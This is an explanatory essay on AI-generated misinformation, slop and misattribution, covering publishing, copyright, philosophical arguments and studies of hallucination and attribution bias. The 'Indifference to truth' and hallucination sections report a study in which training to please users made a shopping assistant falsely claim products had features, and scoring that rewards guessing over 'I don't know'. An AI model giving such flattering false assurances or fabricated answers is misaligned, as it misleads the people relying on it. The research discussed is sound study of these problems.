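# Disinformation, Low-Quality Content and Communication Problems in AI-Generated Text and Art

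## Background: the three problems and the people involved

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, pictures, sound or video in response to a written request, called a prompt. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, people have used them to write and illustrate books, articles, student essays and research papers. Critics have three main complaints: some of the content is false, a lot of it is poor, and its spread makes it harder for writers, publishers and readers to trust one another.

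An invented example shows how the complaints connect. A writer finishing a popular psychology book asks a chatbot for a paragraph on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with their actions. The paragraph is clear and well paced, but it wrongly credits the theory to Stanley Milgram, who ran the obedience experiments, instead of Leon Festinger, who published it in 1957. The writer pastes the paragraph into the book. The editor, who is reading for style and has eleven more chapters to get through, doesn't notice the mistake. A student buys the book and repeats it in an essay.

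The false content here is a single name. The paragraph is arguably poor work too, since the writer added nothing to it, and people can produce whole books this way faster than anyone can read them. Communication failed at several points: the editor assumed that the writer had checked, the student assumed that the editor had, and nobody told either of them about the chatbot. (Dissonance theory is so well known that a current model would very probably name Festinger. Mistakes like this are likelier with obscure work, but an obscure example would be harder to follow.)

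Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody makes or spreads to deceive. The Milgram paragraph is misinformation. If the writer had noticed the error and kept it because Milgram is the better-known name, the paragraph would also be disinformation. Readers usually can't tell the difference from the text alone.

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that an AI model produces. In March 2023, a footnote in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) quoted OpenAI's use of the term. The footnote also cited an article about mistakes ChatGPT had made about the Supreme Court. One was the claim that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, when she had joined the majority. That claim was both a hallucination and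 a misattribution, which means crediting a theory, idea, quotation or work to the wrong person or source. People also misattribute things without using AI. A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist.

Slop is the common name for AI-generated content that people see as low-quality and unwanted. Merriam-Webster made it the 2025 word of the year, according to Fortune's *The word of the year is slop, Merriam-Webster says* (2025). The word meant soft mud in the 1700s and later anything of little value. The dictionary's new sense covers poor digital content that people make with AI, usually in quantity. Whether content is slop is a separate question from whether it is false. "Low quality" is a judgment, and researchers measure it in several ways.

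### How a model produces a sentence, or a picture

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its input is the text so far, and its output is a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Software picks one token, usually from among the likelier ones and with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. This repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole passage of *n* tokens is therefore a product:

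P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". The probabilities come from training, in which a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) over an enormous body of text, so that the tokens people actually wrote become more probable.

Suppose the text so far is "The theory was first proposed by". The model might give the start of Festinger's name a probability of 0.8 and the start of Milgram's 0.1, with the rest spread over other names (these numbers are made up). If the software picks the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities, about one answer in ten will continue with Milgram. Every later token then has to fit a sentence about Milgram, so the next clause may well support the mistake with a university and a decade that suit his career.

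A false attribution reads as smoothly as a true one because the model produces both in the same way, and the two sentences can be identical except for the name. Human writers who are unsure often hedge or leave a gap, and editors learn to check those places. The model's probabilities carry some information about uncertainty, but a chat window doesn't normally display them. Companies train their models further to give true and useful answers, which makes correct names more likely, but a model may still guess at a source when "I don't know" would be a better answer.

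The Authors Guild, a US writers' organization, calls chatbots "text-completion tools, not information tools" in its *AI Best Practices for Authors*. That describes a language model on its own well, but it fits less well when software also fetches documents for the model to work from, as many chatbots now do. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers on getting language models to show their evidence. They counted 25 approaches that rely on what a model has stored in its parameters and 126 that use outside sources. Most commonly, the software retrieves documents first and the model then writes from them. Retrieval alone does not give the reader references, so developers have to add a mechanism for that. In other systems, the model writes its answer first and software then looks for documents to attach to it.

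Retrieval should remove most invented sources, because a document that software has fetched must exist, but the answer may still misreport the document. Attaching sources after the answer is written adds another risk, because the best match for a sentence may be a document that covers the right subject but doesn't support the claim.

Many image generators use a different method, called diffusion. During training, software adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to predict the noise so that the software can subtract it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt, until a clean image remains. (Some newer systems build images piece by piece, much as language models build text.) The user chooses the words, and the program determines the composition, lighting and faces. Images can also be misattributed, as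 when somebody presents a generated image as a photograph of a real event or as the work of a living painter. The image may carry no record of its provenance, meaning who made it and how.

### Four ways to get a source wrong

People often use "hallucinated citation" for any bad reference. It helps to separate four errors, because each needs a different check.

| Error | In the dissonance example | What exposes it |
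| --- | --- | --- |
| The source does not exist | A footnote to a 1961 article by Milgram that nobody wrote | A search of a catalog or the journal's index |
| The source is real, the author is wrong | Festinger's *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, listed under Milgram | Comparing the author as well as the title with the catalog |
| The source is real but does not say what the text claims | Festinger's book, correctly listed, as support for a finding that is not in it | Opening the book and reading it |
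| The idea has no credit | An account of dissonance that names nobody, as if the writer had thought of it | Knowing the literature well enough to recognize the idea |

Software can run thousands of catalog searches, each taking seconds, but reading a book to see whether it supports one sentence can take an afternoon. Any count of bad references based on catalog searches will miss real books that don't support the claims they are cited for. It will also miss uncredited ideas, because there is no reference to look up.

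The more precise a reference is, the less text someone has to read to check it. In the papers that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, 43% of the systems pointed to a whole document, 40% to a paragraph, and only 12% to a sentence. Schreieder and colleagues distinguish between citing, which puts a marker in the text that points to a source; attributing, a broader term for linking content to its sources; and quoting, which reproduces the source's words. Quotations are the easiest to check, because the exact words either appear in the source or don't, but only 13% of the papers dealt with quoting.

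The uncredited idea overlaps with plagiarism. In *AI and Publishing*, a 2026 guide for writers, Jane Friedman explains that people in the book trade use that word in two senses. The first is that AI text copies existing authors. Friedman thinks this charge is usually inaccurate because language models do not work like databases, though copying becomes more likely when a question has only a handful of sources. The second is that a person uses AI text without naming AI as its source. A writer who has not copied Festinger's words could still mislead an editor about who wrote the paragraph.

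### From creator to audience

In traditional publishing, a writer first looks for a literary agent, who represents the book to publishers, and the publishing house then handles editing, design, printing and distribution, according to the Open University's *The Two Publishing Routes*. Shops sell the book to readers. Agents and editors are gatekeepers, people who decide what reaches an audience, as are research journal reviewers and website moderators.

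An agent can judge the writing in a letter and manuscript and ask how the writer produced it. Friedman gives two reasons why agents ask about AI. Some worry about copyright, which a book normally needs before a publisher will buy it, and others don't want clients who use AI. Either way, the agent relies on the writer to answer honestly, which Friedman calls "a big assumption".

An editor reads more closely and can query a doubtful name or ask for the writer's notes, but didn't see the writer work. Publishers also have the author vouch for the text in a contract, and most leave fact-checking largely to the author. Editors can use AI too. Friedman notes that an author who approves an editor's changes is responsible for the final text, so the author may face the consequences if an editor uses AI without saying so.

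A shop has the file, the description and the sales figures, and it can ask creators to disclose whether and how they used AI. Amazon asks this of authors who self-publish through its Kindle Direct Publishing service. According to the Authors Guild, they must declare AI-generated text, images or translations, even if they edited them heavily, but need not declare AI that only corrected or improved their own writing. When the guild wrote its guide, Amazon was not passing these declarations on to buyers, so readers could look up a reference in a book but could not see how the book was made.

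Self-publishing skips most of this. The writer uploads a file and the shop puts it on sale. Some writers hire a freelance editor, but they don't have to. If the writer on dissonance had self-published, the student could have been the first person other than the writer to read the Milgram paragraph.

Some gatekeepers use AI detectors, software that estimates how much of a text or picture came from AI. Detectors typically give a percentage or a label such as "likely AI", and Friedman stresses that they deal "in probabilities, not certainties". They look for habits typical of machine prose, and their error rates vary with the product and the text. A false positive is human work that a detector wrongly marks as AI-made. Scholarly and professional publishers are the main users. As of early 2026, none of the Big Five, the largest US trade houses, had announced that it screened manuscripts this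 way, though nonfiction editors sometimes use a score to start a conversation with an author. Detectors don't check facts, so they could flag a correct paragraph about Festinger because a chatbot wrote it and pass a human-written paragraph about Milgram that is wrong.

### The US copyright rule

Under current US law, copyright does not cover material that has no human author. With AI, the main question is how much the user controls. In its 2023 guidance, the U.S. Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. A user who asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style can expect a poem that fits that description, but the program determines the rhymes, the words of each line and the structure. The user therefore isn't the poem's author, and the law does not accept a machine as one, so the poem has no author.

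The rule leaves room for mixed works. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output, but that copyright can still cover what a person wrote, changed or creatively arranged. Elisa Shupe's novel *AI Machinations*, made with ChatGPT, shows how narrow this protection can be. According to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*, the Office first refused to register the book, then in April 2024 registered Shupe's "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the generated text, but not the text itself. Anyone may copy the book's individual AI-written sentences, but not the book as a whole. In 1997, an appeals court treated a book of supposed messages from spiritual beings in much the same way.

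Courts have so far settled the easiest case, in which a program is named as the only author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture and listed a program, the "Creativity Machine", as its sole author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the judges did not consider whether Thaler could be the author on the grounds that he built and used the machine, because he had given up that argument earlier. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on March 2, 2026, without comment (Scott Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026).

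Jason Allen has asked a federal court to decide whether heavy prompting can amount to authorship. He used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a Colorado State Fair digital art prize in 2022, and argues that the Copyright Office applied the wrong legal standard when it refused to register the work. *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (Romano Law, 2026) reported that the case was still pending in July 2026. The Supreme Court held in 1884 that a photograph could have an author even though a camera made the image, because the picture expressed the photographer's own conception. The Copyright Office believes that someone who only writes prompts lacks the kind of control a photographer has over the result. Friedman notes that British law, unlike American law, recognizes copyright in purely computer-generated works.

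Publishers have a commercial reason to ask how a book was written. A publisher is largely buying the right to stop others from copying the text, and that right may not exist for AI-written passages. An applicant for U.S. copyright registration must disclose any AI-generated material beyond a trivial amount and exclude it from the claim. If the applicant doesn't disclose it, the U.S. Copyright Office may cancel the registration, and a court may disregard a registration that rests on knowingly false information. The Authors Guild warned in 2026 that knowing concealment can amount to fraud on the Office.

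In a standard publishing agreement, the author warrants that the text is original. The Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* explains that this means a human author created it. An author who hides more than a minimal amount of AI text may therefore be in breach, and the publisher may have the right to end the agreement. Using AI to brainstorm, outline or correct a manuscript doesn't affect the author's copyright in their own words, so a publisher that asks only whether a writer "used AI" won't learn whether AI generated any of the text.

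## Why these count as wrongs: the arguments

An error isn't automatically a wrong. Most readers forgive the mistakes in an encyclopedia, for example. People who treat AI-made falsehood as an ethical problem therefore tend to look at how the falsehood came about. The best-known argument of this kind takes its central term, "bullshit", from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

### Indifference to truth

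In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt argued that liars have to keep track of the truth in order to steer people away from it, while bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. A student who hasn't done the reading and writes a confident page on cognitive dissonance may get everything right by luck. The page is still bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, because the student would have written it whether or not it was true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes the passage where Frankfurt says that bullshitters may not deceive anyone about the facts, but they misrepresent what they are up to.

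Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied this to chatbots in 2024. They argue that if a chatbot has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has something like intentions, the best guide to them is its design, and its designers built it to produce text that sounds human. Either way, they conclude, the output is at least "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. "Hard" bullshit also requires an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They think chatbots may produce that too, but admit that this depends on disputed views about whether a program can intend anything.

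Those who call chatbots bullshitters distinguish them from rocks, which don't care about truth either, because chatbots produce sentences that look like assertions. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an essay in Scientific American, also objects to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a system that normally perceives the world and has briefly failed, whereas a chatbot's false sentences come from the same process as its true ones.

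The problem with this argument is its breadth. If the process makes the output bullshit, then even a chatbot's sentence correctly crediting Leon Festinger with dissonance theory is bullshit, as Hicks and colleagues accept. Because the word covers every sentence, it doesn't help an editor decide which ones to check. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the charge has implausible implications and that the rhetoric undermines efforts to reduce harm in education. In a shorter piece, *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge calls for concepts that pick out specific kinds of bad output or use.

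The premise about design is also too simple. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, accept that Frankfurt's term fits a model that nobody has adjusted after its initial training. But companies adjust their models partly toward truth and partly toward other goals, such as helpfulness and safety, so a model's indifference to truth is a matter of degree. *The Polite Liar* (2025) places the indifference in the rewards that developers use in training. If those rewards favor convincing answers whether or not they are accurate, the result is "bullshit without bullshitter", a conclusion that doesn't depend on whether the program has a mind.

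That version is testable, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, proposed a measure. For each statement they record *p*, the probability that the model gives to the statement's being true when they put it as a multiple-choice question, and *y*, which is 1 if the model tells a user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

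BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where *r* is the correlation between the two over many statements. If what the model tells users follows its own probabilities closely, the index is near 0. If the two are unrelated, the index is near 1. A consistent liar, who always asserts the opposite, has a correlation near −1 and so also an index near 0, which fits Frankfurt's point that liars keep track of the truth. Honest mistakes score low too: a model that gives Stanley Milgram a high probability as the author of dissonance theory, and then names Milgram, is wrong without being indifferent. Because the index describes a pattern, it can't classify a single sentence.

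Liang and colleagues then tested shopping assistants. A customer wants a certain feature, and the assistant has information that the cheapest product has it, that the product lacks it, or no information either way. Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases with no information and 11.8% of cases where the feature was absent. After further training to satisfy users, those figures rose to 84.5% and 67.9%. The model's own probabilities had shifted much less than its claims, so the training had mainly made the claims depend less on those probabilities. The models were small and are now old, and the training rewarded immediate satisfaction, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current chatbot behaves. But the results make it hard to treat indifference as a fixed property of language models, since the amount depended on what the developers rewarded.

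These arguments don't apply to fiction. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that Frankfurt's charge doesn't fit apologies, because people don't expect an apology to track truth in the way an assertion does. Nor do they expect this of most of a novel, or a picture of a dragon. The philosopher G. A. Cohen proposed judging the content regardless of the attitude behind it, a test that *Chatbot apologies* also discusses. This is closer to what people mean when they call a book slop, and human authors can fail it just as easily.

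### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues prefer a term of their own, "careless speech". It means text that answers a factual prompt, that an average user would reasonably take as accurate, and that has at least one of these faults:

- factual errors or inventions
- reliance on a single viewpoint or school of thought
- missing context
- no sign of uncertainty
- no references
- references that don't come from the text they point to
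- inaccurate summaries of the sources

A chatbot's paragraph that credits Milgram with dissonance theory, confidently and without a reference, has at least three faults: the claim is false, its tone is overconfident, and it cites no source. Wachter and colleagues worry more about small errors that only an expert would notice than about spectacular fabrications.

The arguments concern two harms. The first is that a reader comes away with a false belief, which is trivial in the Milgram case. The second, larger harm builds up over time as people repeat the errors, developers train new models on the results, and the most common account of a subject crowds out the others. Such text is quick and cheap to produce, but finding its mistakes takes time and independent expertise.

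The obvious objection is that the definition is very broad. Almost any short text leaves out context, and a good textbook paragraph may cite no sources and express no doubt. Wachter and colleagues concede that people can reasonably disagree about whether an output counts. That would be tolerable if they were only proposing a philosophical concept, but they want a law requiring companies that provide language models to reduce careless speech. Somebody would have to decide which omissions mislead, and a government or company with that power could favor its own version of events. They propose open, democratic procedures and a wider range of sources, which would reduce this risk but not remove it. They also say that a full account of the harm to society isn't yet possible, so their argument gives a reason to expect harm but doesn't estimate its size.

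I think "careless", as a description of the fault, holds up better than "indifferent".

People can be at fault for carelessness even when they mean no harm. A pharmacist who mixes up two bottles, for example, is to blame if a glance at the label would have prevented the mistake. Wachter and colleagues attribute this kind of carelessness to the companies that decide how to build and train an AI program. They don't think the program itself can be careful or careless.

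### Disinformation without a deceiver

The usual definition of disinformation, described in *Knowledge and Disinformation*, requires an intention to mislead. In *What Is Disinformation?*, Fallis (2015) thinks this leaves out too much, and defines disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading people.

Information can get the function of misleading people in two ways. Somebody may design it to mislead, as a forger does, or its source may systematically benefit when people are misled. Fallis's example of the second is the false alarm call. Some animals give alarm calls with no predator nearby about 10 to 15 percent of the time. Others of their species run off, and the caller eats the food they leave behind. A squirrel needn't understand what a false belief is to do this, because the food keeps the behavior going. Fallis sees a human parallel in websites that gain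 readers from conspiracy theories that the people spreading them sincerely believe. The definition excludes honest mistakes. When the *Chicago Tribune* printed "Dewey Defeats Truman" in 1948, nobody intended the error and the paper had nothing to gain from it.

The Milgram paragraph resembles the *Tribune* headline, since nobody benefits from the wrong name. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant looks more like the squirrel. Its training rewarded answers that satisfied customers, and false assurances did, so the training reinforced them. Invented references could resemble either case. If developers reward a confident answer over "I don't know", they may also be reinforcing the inventions. But Fallis's definition requires a benefit from people being misled, and a company may benefit only from answers that read well, which is hard to tell for any particular sentence.

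The broad definition of disinformation is useful for finding it, because investigators can look for who benefits as well as who intended it. But that definition covers forgers, sincere believers and squirrels alike, so the narrower one works better for assigning blame. Both definitions can apply when somebody fails to correct an error. Fallis argues that if a source sees that it is misleading people and has the chance to correct the error but doesn't, it is no longer misleading them by accident. A publisher that learns about the Milgram error and keeps selling the e-book unchanged is in that position and can't plead ignorance.

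### Who answers for an error nobody intended

Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, observes that when people rely on AI for drafting and advice, it may be unclear how to divide responsibility among the developer, the business that deploys the system and the user. People tend to treat a chatbot as a collaborator whose judgment they can defer to, even when they know it has no understanding. Hicks and colleagues similarly write in *Scientific American* that talking about the program as an agent may shift blame away from its users and programmers.

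The case against developers is that they choose what training rewards and whether the interface shows uncertainty, and that they can lower the error rate for all users at once. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Wachter said that current incentives favor limiting companies' liability and maximizing profit over making the technology more truthful. Wachter and colleagues found few duties to tell the truth in EU law, most of which apply only to particular professions, sectors or state bodies. The precedent they consider most promising is a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

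Developers can reply that they warn people. ChatGPT, for example, carried a notice that it might produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts. Wachter and colleagues answer that such notices are easy to miss and compete with marketing claims about how capable the systems are. How much a warning excuses developers surely depends on who reads it. A professional author can act on one by checking a name in a library catalog, which takes a minute and no subject expertise, but a twelve-year-old doing homework may not know there is anything to check.

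The psychology book's author was also the only person who knew that a chatbot had written the paragraph, so the case against the author is strong. The publisher didn't know, but it chose to leave fact-checking to authors and earns money from the book.

Blaming the author does not seem to make the developer less to blame, because the author, developer and publisher had different jobs. The author is responsible for the sentence, the developer for how often its product makes such mistakes and how confidently it presents them, and the publisher for whether anyone checks and how fast it corrects errors. An author can be fully to blame for the sentence while the developer remains to blame for the error rate, though in practice each of the three can point to the other two.

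### Credit for ideas, and credit for using AI

Copyright protects the words of Festinger's book but not the theory, so a writer who credits the theory to Milgram hasn't taken anything Festinger owned. Misattribution can cost a living researcher money, because recognition leads to jobs and grants. Festinger died in 1989, so his only remaining claim would be to an accurate record of who did what, and philosophers disagree about whether the dead can have claims at all. The reader's interest is easier to defend, because a student who looks for dissonance theory in Milgram's work won't find it. Milgram's reputation is also at stake, since people may hold him to claims he never made.

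Misplaced credit is much older than AI. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed, half in jest, that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer, and he credited the idea to the sociologist Robert Merton. The fair comparison for a chatbot's misattributions is therefore how often human writers credit the wrong person, although human mistakes don't excuse the chatbot's.

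Obscure researchers probably have the most to lose. Wachter and colleagues note that models favor strings of text that appear often in their training data. If so, errors should tend to move credit from little-known researchers to famous ones. A researcher with one good idea and forty citations is also more easily harmed by such errors than someone as well known as Festinger.

Klenk reports an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues, published in 2023, that people who write with AI are open to blame if the result is bad but don't deserve matching praise if it is good. The author takes the blame for the chatbot's wrong name, but nobody would have congratulated the author on that sentence if the chatbot had correctly named Festinger. One explanation is that praise usually rewards skill or effort, which the machine supplied, while blame requires only that the person could have checked and didn't.

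The argument that AI use reduces credit is most convincing when the user does least. Someone who designs a study, interprets the results and asks a chatbot to tidy the English has still done the part that deserves credit. Klenk suggests that AI could help non-native speakers in this way, by separating the skill of communicating ideas from the skill of having and testing them. Some philosophers call AI output an authorless work, while Hurshman and colleagues, cited by Klenk, compare the user to the senior author of a scientific article. If credit does fall with AI use but blame does not, users have a reason not to disclose it, and any penalty that readers impose on people who admit using AI adds to that reason.

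### Lemons

The objections so far concern false or misattributed content. A book can also be bad even if it is accurate and properly credited. The main argument that bad books harm people who never read them comes from economics.

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how poor goods can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. His main example was used cars, and a "lemon" is American slang for a car with hidden faults. Suppose that a good book is worth 10 to a reader and a poor one is worth 2, and that the reader can't tell which is which before buying. The most the reader will pay is the average value. If *s* is the share of poor books, that is

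price = 10 × (1 − s) + 2 × s = 10 − 8s

When 10 percent of the books are poor, the reader will pay 9.2. When 50 percent are poor, the reader will pay 6. A careful writer who needs 7 to make the work worthwhile can stay in the first market but has to leave the second. The writer breaks even when 37.5 percent of the books are poor.

When some careful writers leave, the price can fall and drive out others. Suppose 50 of 100 books are poor, and half of the careful writers need 7 per book while the other half need only 5. At a price of 6, the 25 writers who need 7 leave. Now 50 of the remaining 75 books are poor, so the average value drops to about 4.7 and the writers who need 5 leave too, although they would have accepted 6. Only poor books are left, at a price of 2. Readers also lose, because they would have paid 10 for books that careful writers would have written for 7.

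Nobody in this example has to lie, which makes it less clear that anyone has done wrong. But the seller of a poor book gets 6 for something worth 2, only because the book looks as if it might be careful work. This differs from what people generally call competition, where a cheaper rival also costs other sellers money. Market dilution is a separate problem, in which each work earns less because many cheap substitutes enter the same market. It can happen even when readers know what they are buying.

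Book buyers are also better informed than Akerlof's car buyers. They can read a sample, follow an author they like or look at reviews, and one disappointed reader can warn thousands, because every copy of a book is the same. Shops don't price each book at the average value of their stock, so distrust might reduce sales of unknown authors instead of lowering prices. The model fits new writers best, because they have no reputation to protect them. It also isn't specific to AI, because whether a book counts as a lemon depends on its quality and not on how it was made.

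### What polish used to tell an editor

Akerlof's problem eases if good sellers can prove that they are good. Michael Spence, another economist, showed in 1973 when this works, using job applicants who get a degree partly to impress employers. A signal is informative if it costs capable people less than it costs others, and if the reward lies between the two costs:

cost to the careful writer < reward < cost to the careless writer

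Suppose a serious reading from an editor is worth 5 units of time and effort to any writer. Producing clean, well-organized prose takes a careful writer 2 units and a careless one 8. The careful writer polishes the manuscript and the careless one doesn't, so the editor can tell them apart by the first page. If a chatbot reduces the effort to 0.1 for both, both polish their manuscripts, and the editor can no longer tell them apart this way. The editor has to read further into every manuscript or go back to judging each one by a guess at the average quality.

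But polish was never a clean signal of care, because it also reflected schooling, money for a freelance editor and whether the writer grew up speaking the language. A careful writer working in a second language might also have faced a cost of 8, and editors would have turned that writer away for the wrong reason. Easy access to fluent prose removes this unfairness, along with the information polish gave about care. Whether selection becomes fairer then depends largely on what editors use instead. Most writers can share notes and drafts or discuss their argument. Most can't get a recommendation from somebody the editor already knows, yet that may be the easiest thing to ask for when there are many submissions.

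### The case for slop

Complaints about cheap production have often been wrong. In 1492 the German abbot Johannes Trithemius wrote *In Praise of Scribes*, urging monks to keep copying books by hand despite the printing press, and had it printed two years later. Victorian critics blamed cheap serial fiction, the "penny dreadfuls", for turning boys into criminals.

*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) compares AI slop to what the critic Clement Greenberg called kitsch, formulaic commercial culture for the urban masses. Greenberg attacked kitsch in 1939, singling out the songs of Tin Pan Alley and the pictures of Norman Rockwell. Those songs are now part of the "Great American Songbook", and Rockwell has a museum. Kommers and colleagues think that AI slop may likewise have aesthetic value, and that people can find meaning in it even if it is inferior. Their examples include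 a conversation with a simulated Power Ranger and a realistic picture of oneself walking on the moon.

Their other argument is about demand. Many people want things that have too small an audience for anyone to produce. If 40 people would each pay 10 for a history of their village's bus service, but writing it costs 2,000, nobody will write it. If AI cuts the cost to 50, somebody might. The result may be mediocre, but those 40 people had no history to read before.

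This works best for things that people make for themselves or for a small group that knows what it is getting. It works less well for someone who uploads 300 such books to a shop and leaves strangers to sort them. Kommers and colleagues ask why slop keeps spreading if it has so little value. One answer, from the lemons model, is that poor goods can sell because buyers can't recognize them in time. Kommers and colleagues don't assume that every use is benign, either, and they list propaganda for dictators and a stream of trivial scientific papers among the things slop can produce.

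The comparison with kitsch also has a gap. People remember Rockwell but have forgotten most of the commercial art of 1939, so the work that survives is poor evidence of what was typical. Rockwell's pictures also took skill and time, whereas Kommers and colleagues list low effort among slop's defining features, along with superficial competence and suitability for mass production. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) reports a further objection, that the defense risks overlooking hidden social harms, privacy and the erosion of creative communities. Still, the defense refutes the simplest version of the complaint, that work is bad just because it is cheap and machine-made.

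Most of the remaining disagreement is about quantities, and the bookshop example shows that changing one of them can change the outcome. When half the books were poor, the careful writer who needed 7 had to leave. If samples and reviews let readers spot and avoid half of the poor books, readers choose among 50 good books and 25 poor ones, the average value is about 7.3, and the writer stays. Theory can't determine what share of the poor books real readers catch. It also can't determine how often chatbots credit the wrong person, how many readers believe the chatbots, or how much book revenue has changed.

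## Tests of how often AI models credit the wrong source

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Without searching the web, each chatbot gave a different wrong title. They placed the degree at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007, but Kalai finished in 2001. Large models rarely make this mistake about Einstein's dissertation, and Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with that difference.

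### Why rare facts go wrong

Consider an easier task than writing: sorting statements into true and false. A program gets a pile in which half the statements are true and half are plausible errors, and it marks a statement as true if the language model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for a model fresh from its first stage of training on a large body of text, roughly

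error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

The exact inequality subtracts two terms from the right-hand side. One is small when there are many more plausible errors than truths, and the other is small when the model's probabilities are about right on average.

Spelling follows patterns, so models can easily sort correct spellings from wrong ones, and they rarely misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text never gave a person's birthday, a model has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Its error rate when sorting right dates from wrong ones is then near 0.5, little better than chance, so its error rate when writing the date must be close to 1.

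Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts are like this. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good guide to how much the sample has missed. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This assumes that the text has no errors, which is optimistic. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that don't exist, calls it well established that models fabricate more about rarer subjects.

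This doesn't fully explain fabricated references. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) opens with invented article titles as an example of hallucination, but concludes that statistics alone doesn't make them unavoidable, because a published article usually appears in the training text more than once. Even a model that lacks a fact could output "I don't know."

Kalai and colleagues think models guess instead because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a 25 percent chance of naming the right author, a guess earns 0.25 points on average and silence earns 0, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer costs a point, the guess earns

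0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5

and silence is better. More generally, if a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, guessing pays only when the model's chance of being right is above *t*. To discourage any guess with less than a 90 percent chance, a test would have to take off nine points. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, published an example alongside the paper. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined 52 percent. The older model ranks slightly higher on accuracy alone. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini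 would score −4.

Kalai and colleagues based their argument about scoring on incentives and didn't test whether retraining a model under different scoring would make it fabricate less. But in OpenAI's figures, two models answered about the same share of questions correctly, while one gave wrong answers almost three times as often as the other.

### Who said it

If a model identifies White authors more often than Black authors in an attribution test, the model may be biased, or the White authors may be better known. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriBench, a test built to separate these two explanations.

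The researchers started from a collection of 500,000 quotations and kept those of 5 to 30 words, with at most ten per author. The authors in that collection were 82 percent White and 64 percent male. The researchers took each author's race and gender from Wikidata, a public database, where it had an entry. Otherwise, they asked two language models and kept the author only if both gave the same answer. When they checked 200 authors by hand, they found two with wrong labels.

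The logarithm of the number of Google results for an author's name served as the measure of fame. Black women were the smallest group, so for each Black woman a program looked for a Black man, a White woman and a White man with a similar number of results, then took the same number of quotations from each of the four. The White men had about three times as many results as the Black women before this matching, but the groups' averages were almost identical afterwards. The main set has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors. A second set, with 7,656 quotations, compares Asian, Black, Latino and White authors.

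Berman and colleagues then asked 11 models to identify the author of each quotation. The most accurate, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were correct about 25 to 27 percent of the time on the main set and 21 to 23 percent on the second. Several others, including Llama-4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored below 10 percent.

GPT-5.1 was right 26.7 percent of the time on the main set and named nobody in about 13 percent of its answers, so it named the wrong person in about 60 percent. The wrong names are more worrying than the low accuracy, since a typical author here has around 100,000 Google results and few people could place a stray sentence by someone that obscure. With a point deducted for each wrong answer, the model would have scored better by never answering.

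GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were about 10 percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group in the main set. Accuracy was lowest for Black women throughout. In the second set, nine of the 11 models identified White authors at least twice as often as Latino or Asian authors.

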